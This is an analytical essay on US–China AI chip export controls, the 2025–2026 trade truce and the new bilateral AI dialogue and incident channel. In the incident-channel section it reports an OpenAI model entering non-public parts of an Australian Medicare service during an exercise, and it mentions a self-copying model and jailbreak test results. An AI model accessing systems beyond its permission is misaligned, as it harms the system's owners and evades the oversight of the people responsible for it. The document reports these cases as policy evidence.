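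Washington also loosened controls on two AI chips. Nvidia had designed one of them, the H20, to stay within the October 2023 limits. It does much less arithmetic than the company's leading chips, but its fast memory is useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. (Larkin places the halt after the Geneva trade talks in May, but Nvidia disclosed it in April.) In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly tied the decision to the deal on rare earth magnets.

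In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The payment was legally doubtful because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. It also undermined the security argument for the controls, since taking a share of the revenue would not reduce any danger that the H20 would help China's army. If there was no such danger, the government had little reason to have stopped the sales.

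China then discouraged its own companies from buying the chip. At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses, which Nvidia denied. Beijing had wanted the restriction lifted, but it apparently did not want its companies to depend on a chip that Washington had already cut off once.

The decision on the H200 went further. By the measure of processing power that BIS uses, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. BIS changed its rules on 13 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained above the limits. To qualify for that review, an exporter had to meet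 several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not cause shortages for American customers.
- The total processing power of the chips shipped to China must not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers in the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, including anyone using the chips remotely, and the chips must not go to military users.

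The US government arranged to collect its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China. This avoided explicitly charging for a licence.

The H200 decision is harder to count as a concession to Beijing than the H20 decision. The White House's list of what was agreed in Busan does not include it, and the administration defended the sales as a way to help American industry and keep Chinese developers using American technology. Still, Trump announced it less than six weeks after meeting Xi and said that Xi had responded positively. It also changed the treatment of chips that the 2022 rules were meant to keep from China, whereas the Affiliates Rule had been in force for only six weeks when it was suspended.

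### What did the bargaining cost, and what did it buy?

CSIS makes the fullest case against trading controls for concessions. It argues that the United States used to adjust controls only when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. If Washington trades them for soybeans and minerals, allies have reason to doubt that the controls were ever about security. The Dutch or Japanese government might restrict its companies' sales to China at Washington's request, only to find that Washington has allowed American companies to resume theirs.

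Lifting a control does not necessarily undo its effects. When the United States briefly cut off chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese companies developing alternatives, and CSIS found that the urgency to develop them continued after the ban ended. China also learned how well its own controls worked. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, which its truce with Washington did not cover. In the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent, and rare earth shipments fell by 78 percent.

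The argument for the bargain is that it brought stability. When the two governments extended the truce in September 2026, China said the extension created a stable environment for economic cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The State Council's tariff commission also described a relatively stable and predictable setting for business. Beijing has an obvious interest in presenting American restraint as sensible, but the events of 2026 give the argument some support. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the extension on 23 September after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng, was also discussing an AI dialogue and an incident channel with Chinese leaders. Those discussions would probably have gone badly in the second week of October 2025.

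The truce settled little, however. Bessent said China was meeting its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Rao (2026) wrote in *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions* that expectations for the Washington summit were low because of unresolved disputes over trade and competition in AI. Each side could still bring back its suspended measures, and CSIS warned that such a ceasefire left the underlying dispute in place. It suggested talks on the controls themselves, covering how each government lists and delists companies, checks buyers and regulates goods made abroad.

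CSIS makes the stronger argument about the controls' credibility. Before Geneva in 2024, American officials could say that technology protection was not up for negotiation, and their record supported them. After 2025, a Chinese delegate had good reason to test that claim. But Washington changed its position because of the threat to its mineral supply, which came through the trade channel. China's complaints at the AI talks in Geneva had produced nothing. Beijing has a stronger position in trade talks, so it has little to gain from bargaining over chips at a meeting on AI risk unless Washington starts offering chips in exchange for safety commitments.

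### Did the suspensions still hold in November 2026?

They did, though reports give several expiry dates because the two governments suspended separate measures in separate orders.

| Suspended measure | First expiry | Expiry after extension |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth and related rules of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
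| Chinese near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, with stricter graphite checks | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The American date comes from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On 9 November MOFCOM extended its pause on the October rules, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MOFCOM had suspended the gallium clause for longer from the start, so that suspension ran out later.

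China also renewed two other suspensions for two months from 10 November. The first suspends an April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that exporters may apply to supply these organisations but still need a licence. The second suspends a 24 percent tariff on American goods, leaving a 10 percent tariff in place. American courts had struck down many of Trump's tariffs, and China's tariff commission warned that China would adjust its own measures if Washington replaced those tariffs under a different law.

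The American pause on new controls ended before the suspensions did. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Nine days later MOFCOM nevertheless extended the gallium suspension to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. China's ban on supplying the American military, in force since December 2024, remained in place.

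## Did the talks of 2026 survive new controls?

The Busan truce gave the two governments a fairly calm year to try talking about AI again. Trump and Xi planned four meetings for 2026, and the officials who ran the trade talks also began to handle AI. Both countries still added restrictions on each other's technology, so 2026 is the best available test of whether talks on AI risk can continue while controls tighten.

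### From Beijing to New York

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May. They agreed to start government talks on AI, which would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Both governments also began to call their relationship one of "strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) treats the phrase as a Chinese idea that the White House repeated, and notes that it refers to politics and trade as much as to weapons.

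CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. If so, China wanted good relations partly to limit the controls, while Washington wanted to discuss AI and remain free to tighten them. In early June, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, pointed out that the summit had brought no new export controls.

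By then BIS had already issued new guidance, confirming on 31 May that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence for advanced chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure about the 2023 requirement. The Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June. The order that kept two Anthropic models from all foreigners followed four days later. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called its reach unprecedented.

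Preparations for the talks continued despite the new controls. On 21 July Reuters reported that the AI talks would take place in September, and Trump confirmed this two days later. According to Asia Times (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The talks were to cover how to regulate powerful models that could change military power, help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure and upset labour markets.

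Putting the Treasury in charge was a change from Geneva, where the National Security Council and the State Department had led. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's technology envoy survived the change of administration. Bessent already met Vice-Premier He Lifeng regularly about trade, so those meetings were probably the easiest place to restart talks on AI.

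American rhetoric did not soften before the talks. Less than two weeks beforehand, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

The two delegations met in New York around 20 September. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that he and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had a "very successful engagement" on trade and AI, and reports that he said they had discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue. MOFCOM described the meeting as the first session of such a dialogue. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the session took place under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The rest of the round dealt with tariff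 cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and extending the truce.

Neither account names a danger that the officials discussed. A conversation about setting up a dialogue can fairly count as its first session, but it is weak evidence that the two sides discussed the technical risks in more depth than they had in Geneva. The setting had changed a good deal, though. MOFCOM had been absent from Geneva, but it was a main participant in the New York negotiation that included the AI talks.

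MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended nearly the opposite. They wanted regular meetings between technical experts from both governments, with no bargaining, and thought any talks on export controls should be held separately.

### The incident channel

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments published almost identical accounts of their agreement on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

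The differences are small. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and gives the timing of the next exchange as "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), did not use it.

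The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, separately from the incident channel. This work belongs to the security channel, unlike the AI dialogue so far. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Trump agreed to all this without accepting that AI was cause for alarm. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes him as repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An incident channel suits that position because it obliges each government to tell the other about an accident but does not limit what either can build.

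Existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to AI accidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, criticizes them as slow and lacking in expertise. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, and a model that is copying itself between computers could do a great deal in that time. The people who answer may also not know enough about AI to judge what they are hearing.

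Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks can continue if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The maritime talks are only partly encouraging as a model, because China cancelled them in 2022 over a political dispute about Taiwan, even though their subject was narrow and technical.

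Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He said the dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", and warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. He also said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

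The American side expected the two countries to exchange testing practices. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human authority over decisions.

### October's restrictions

By the time Bessent spoke, each government had announced a new restriction on AI. China's came first, on 16 October, when MOFCOM proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who access a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public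 through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

MOFCOM said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But until a final list comes into force, exporters must register before sending any technology on the draft list abroad, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

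The draft may complicate joint safety work. An American laboratory already needs a licence to give Zhipu an unreleased model. If the final Chinese list covers Zhipu's unreleased models, Zhipu would need permission to send one to an American laboratory. The list would also let MOFCOM offer concessions on AI in negotiations, where until now it has mainly had minerals to offer.

The American restriction ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Unlike an export control, it denied Chinese companies customers rather than technology. On 20 October, MOFCOM condemned the order and recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets as an abuse of national security. It then urged Washington to "make good use of" the AI dialogue, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

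MOFCOM presented the dialogue as a place to deal with the complaint and did not threaten to leave it. That improves the dialogue's chances of survival, but the more time the two sides spend on market access and sanctions, the less they will have for AI accidents, much as happened in Geneva.

### What the remote-access rule requires

American export controls had mainly governed where chips went. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its model over the internet. On 15 November BIS announced a rule to close this route, and it filed the rule for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

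Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two separate licence requirements. One applies worldwide and depends on who uses the data centre. The other depends on the chips' destination country.

| Situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A supplier sends advanced chips to any country, knowing that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent | A licence |
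| A data centre receives its chips for other customers and later switches to providing that much power to Chinese companies | A licence for the change of use |
| A data centre was already doing so before 19 November 2026 | A licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or the risk of future export restrictions |
| A supplier sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, whoever the data centre's customers are |
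| A supplier sends them to a qualifying American-owned company in one of those five countries | No licence on account of the country, but the supplier must report the shipment |

The American-owned company in the last row still needs to watch its customers, because the worldwide requirement applies to it too. That requirement covers companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

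"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses for chips. BIS calculates it by multiplying the operations a chip does per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Leading AI developers use tens of thousands of chips or more, so a Chinese company could still rent enough to run a modest service or do small experiments, but not enough to train a leading model.

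A data centre in Japan with 1,000 H200s stays below the threshold if it rents 500 to a Chinese company's subsidiary, but the chips need a licence if it rents out all 1,000. The operator can't avoid this by putting 500 in each of two buildings if a network joins them, because BIS counts linked data centres together. A manufacturer can't avoid it by building the American chips into a foreign-made server either.

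The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries and makes it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that covered the weights of AI models. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as contestable, so operators who thought they had acted lawfully may now have to defend those rentals. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but the rule applies in the meantime.

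The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury was also leading the AI dialogue, and Bessent was about to travel to China with Trump.

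The timing may have had more to do with US domestic politics than with China, though it looks provocative. The Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's handling of the problem.

### China's response and the Shenzhen meeting

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Because MOFCOM's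 threat was conditional, Washington still had time to compromise and China was not committed to acting.

Both ministries said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed, and MOFCOM referred to a consensus between the presidents. The published American accounts of the presidents' meetings contain no promise to stop issuing chip controls, although CSIS had found at least an implicit one in the London trade deal of 2025. Beijing evidently thinks the truce should restrain new controls, or finds it useful to say so. Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue.

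Two days later Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug and reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader in China since taking power. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and Xi spoke of managing differences.

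On 20 November Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that competition over AI would not affect this understanding. He also said that remote access to chips "has been curtailed", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

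An agreement like that would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent gave two very different versions of it. The first would forbid a drone that picks its own target, while the second might not, because such a drone makes a military decision without taking a major military action.

Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in Lima and of AI in general in Washington. Xi's opening remarks, as reported by Ng, are about the relationship as a whole and don't mention military AI. Past American summaries have only sometimes matched Chinese statements. In September the two governments' AI texts matched almost word for word. In May the White House announced agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association found that Chinese statements confirmed neither. An interview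 given by one side is also weaker evidence than the written Lima statement, for which both governments published matching language. Until a Chinese text confirms the understanding, it is safest to treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation.

### After the summit

MOFCOM's best-documented step after its threat was a conciliatory one, extending its gallium suspension a week later. It could still retaliate later, or slow down mineral licences without announcing it. But it has reasons to wait. The trade truce and the gallium suspension both expire in January, before existing data centres have to get their licences in February. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in Miami in mid-December, when they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

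It is less clear what happened to the AI dialogue. Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November. By 17 November they had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In his CNBC interview, he described what the presidents agreed but mentioned no session between officials. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, their officials may have met without publicity, or they may have missed the deadline. By contrast, the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it within a week.

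### Why did contact continue?

Contact between the presidents clearly survived the new controls. The evidence that the AI dialogue did is weaker, because its one documented session took place in September, when most new American chip controls were on hold and nearly two months before the remote-access rule. A meeting of technical officials after 16 November would be stronger evidence.

The Shenzhen meeting is also a weak test, because Xi was hosting the APEC summit and refusing to see the American president there would have been embarrassing and damaging. The meeting does show that China doesn't automatically break off contact over a new chip control, which is consistent with its behaviour since 2022.

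There are other explanations for why the two sides kept talking, and they imply different things about the future.

**New alarm about AI.** American participants said that Chinese officials in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic worry. Singer told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that by July 2026 Chinese officials were asking whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. Employees at leading American laboratories were meanwhile calling for the companies to slow down. If fear of accidents keeps the talks going, they could survive quite severe controls, because the danger grows as models become more capable. This explanation best fits the incident channel, which is hard to explain as a favour to either side's exporters. It fits Trump less well, because he has dismissed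 the danger.

**The leaders' wish for calm.** Trump and Xi had invested heavily in their meetings and the truce, and the AI dialogue may simply have been one of the agreements that leaders need from such meetings. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. This would explain why the dialogue was part of the trade talks and why there is little detail about what it covered. If so, the dialogue is fragile, because it depends on the truce and on these two presidents. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and American politics would test the détente.

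**Weaker Chinese demand for American chips.** Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry. If China no longer wants the chips much, a control on them does it little harm and gives it little reason to walk out of the talks. But weak orders can have other causes. Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20 the year before, and Chinese companies that could rent better chips abroad had less need to import the H200. The remote-access rule threatened that rental access. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. That would be serious harm, so low demand is the least convincing of these explanations.

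The presidents probably kept meeting mainly because of the wish for calm, but alarm about AI was probably the main reason an incident channel was on their agenda. One year's events aren't enough to separate the two influences, because relations stayed warm while AI incidents multiplied. It would be easier to separate them in a year when the truce collapsed and the incidents continued.

### What is still unknown about the channel

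Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive information.

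An incident in Australia shows how hard it could be to set the threshold. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, some officials would have treated this as a minor breach that the company could report itself. Others would have wanted an immediate call, because an American AI had entered a Chinese government system without permission and Beijing might take it for espionage.

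In the same case, Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government can only warn its rival about incidents it knows of, so the channel will be slow unless companies on both sides have to report incidents quickly to their own authorities.

It is also unknown whether defence officials take part. The officials publicly identified with the September talks work on finance and trade, and the work on military crisis communications is a separate project. Finance officials could pass on a warning about a model that had disrupted a bank. They would be much less useful if an AI system had interfered with a radar or a missile warning network. The two militaries would then need to talk to each other, and their telephone line still requires two days' notice.

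## Does denying technology make China more willing to cooperate, or less?

When Trump and Xi agreed to AI talks in May 2026, most of the American chip controls were in force. Supporters of the controls credited American strength with persuading China to talk. Critics thought the controls gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust anything the Americans proposed in the talks. Both groups want China to accept limits on dangerous AI, but they disagree about whether a country is more willing to accept limits when it is far behind.

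### Falling behind as a reason to negotiate

McGuire makes the fullest case for pressure. He argues that as long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that might stop it, and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise anyway. He wants Washington to close every loophole in the controls until China is so far behind that it sees American AI as a profound threat. He argues that China would then want a deal that put even modest limits on American systems, and would comply for fear that those systems would catch it cheating. He prefers this to loosening the controls and trusting China to behave, or waiting for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

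In May 2026, McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He writes that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead would be four times as capable as its rival, and one 24 months ahead 64 times as capable. He thinks such a lead is possible because China is short of computing power. He expected China to produce about 2 percent as much of it as American firms in 2026.

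He gave more detail in a debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that even on generous assumptions, Huawei would make about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. Its best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap would grow to 17 times in two years. By 2027 or 2028, China might not have enough chips of its own to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

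Other estimates support McGuire on chips more than on the lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy memo published on 14 May 2026, also puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027. (McGuire's 2 percent for 2026 covers all American firms, not only Nvidia.) But Chinese laboratories also smuggle chips and rent them abroad, so production figures understate the computing power they can use. *2028* cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. China would still have around 9 percent of the American total.

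Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", and Mallaby put it at three to six months. More recent evidence also suggests a narrow gap. In September, Xiao described shock in Silicon Valley at how close the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come to the best American ones. The real gap may be wider, because such comparisons cover only released models and American laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. None of this evidence shows the lead growing towards 18 months, but it all predates the remote-access rule, which took effect in November and closes one of the loopholes McGuire complained about.

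In its memo, Anthropic says that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the American advantage is large, but it says little about why. Most of the memo is about a different benefit of a lead. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese laboratories are nearly level, companies will release models with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic does show why safety talks would be useful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a safety argument for them.

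Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also credited American strength. The news site Domino Theory reports that he doubted the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China had held the same lead. He was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one, which doesn't show whether a lead of 24 months would work better than one of eight. He also did not say how much of the American lead he attributed to export controls.

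Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, concludes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that pressure is working. In Beijing he met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists, who complained about export controls, then limits on remote access, then company listings, and then asked to talk about managing risk. He also concludes that the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage.

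Yet the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were already in force during the Geneva talks. Over the next two years Washington tightened its limits on chipmaking tools but agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China, so it is hard to argue that a shortage of chips explains China's new interest. Anthropic's Mythos model, which Beall also mentions, is a more likely cause. If so, China was responding to what American AI could do, which would support McGuire's point about fear but not necessarily his point about controls.

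Beall also reports a conversation that counts against the argument from leverage. He told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this had not ended well for the Soviet Union. McGuire finds the same belief among Chinese military strategists, who think Soviet arms control concessions hastened the country's decline. A government that has drawn this lesson has good reason to avoid agreeing to limits while it is the weaker side. McGuire's plan would work only if China's fear of American AI outweighed that belief.

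### Why pressure could backfire

Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who wrote a reply to the Anthropic memo. He said Anthropic had not explained how closer work on safety could survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial". He also thought publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks harder.

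Triolo had made a broader case in 2025 in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He argues that safety rules can't work worldwide without China's government and companies, and that American policy was preventing any worldwide rules. He also thinks this policy raises the risk of war. If both governments believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the other, the one that fears it is losing might attack data centres, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. This is a serious problem for McGuire's plan, which relies on frightening China, because a frightened government may negotiate but may also decide to act before its position gets worse.

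Zilan Qian, a researcher from China, objects to calling export controls "AI safety". Silicon Ranch's published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, summarises her argument. Qian describes American researchers who assumed that a Chinese person interested in safety would also support the controls, or even help with research on them. She thinks that equating export controls with safety damages the cause of safety in China.

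The reply accepts her account of these blunders but defends the label. It argues that the risk of catastrophe falls if fewer countries have powerful AI, but that the controls also determine which countries those are, so Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to like the result. It adds that the same people rarely work on both controls and engagement, citing RAND as an organisation that works on controls, and METR and Concordia as organisations that lead engagement. The division isn't clear-cut, since RAND has also published advice on talking to China. Silicon Ranch concedes that stopping China from developing leading models hampers engagement unnecessarily, and suggests banning chip sales while allowing broad, monitored access to cloud computing. Washington has since done nearly the opposite, approving some H200 sales and restricting remote access.

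How American officials label chip controls matters because some Chinese commentators already suspect that safety is a pretext. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. An American official who defends chip controls as a safety measure makes that suspicion more reasonable.

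Xiao is less worried about the controls themselves than about contradictory signals. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, she writes, while it expands sanctions and treats China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat. She also criticises Beijing for calling for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which has left the Americans to shape much of it. As a modest remedy, she recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue and stop presenting every development in AI as part of their rivalry.

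Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if "on-chip verification" becomes useful. On-chip verification means building features into chips that let an inspector check how their owners have used them. American designers could add such features to chips they sell to China, but they would have no control over Huawei's chips, which Chinese laboratories use more as American ones become harder to get. Ding accepts that the controls may be worth this drawback but wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

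### Chips for safety

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023. He told The Wire China in 2026 that he had changed his mind after eight days in China and about 30 conversations about AI, in which people raised safety without prompting. He admits that this is a small sample, and his translator warned him that the Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

Mallaby would open talks with the controls in place and consider loosening or removing them if a pact required it. Under the pact, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to follow because none of them has a full set of AI technology of its own.

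China already has some of the regulation it would need to cooperate on AI risk. According to Lawfare, companies that register generative AI must document where their training data came from, pass tests covering 31 listed risks and file emergency plans. But the system screens for forbidden content more than for dangerous capabilities. Keeping its best models closed would be a bigger change for China, since its companies have won users around the world by releasing them openly.

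Some critics doubt that such a pact could work. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, questions the comparison with nuclear treaties. A warhead looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can repair software or attack it, so it would be hard to define what a treaty forbids. McGuire thinks that an agreement reached now could not be verified and that China would probably break it.

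Even if an inspector caught China cheating, Washington could not easily take back what it had given in exchange. McGuire told Mallaby that a halt in chip exports would take a few years to have its effect, presumably because China would keep using the chips it had already bought. China could break a promise much faster, by letting one company publish a dangerous model that nobody could then recall. Beijing has reason for doubt too, because after Washington's reversals over the H20, a promise of lasting access would not be very convincing.

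Renting out computing power might be easier to reverse than selling chips. McGuire acknowledged in the podcast that an American cloud company could in principle cut off its Chinese customers at once. Mallaby doubted that a company could identify them all, since some might hide behind front accounts.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a different exchange, a treaty that would restrict AI development only if models came close to causing global threats. Limits on computing power, applied equally to both countries, would enforce the treaty and replace the controls Washington now imposes on China. Beijing might find this easier to accept than a promise of more chips because it would end the discrimination as well as the shortage, but the treaty would depend even more heavily on verification.

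Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much the controls are worth in a negotiation, because restricted chips still reach China and AI progress depends less on hardware than it did. If that is right, Washington would lose little by trading the controls away, but Beijing would not offer much for them. Complaints from Chinese laboratory heads suggest that they value the chips more highly than Chatham House does.

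### What the race models predict

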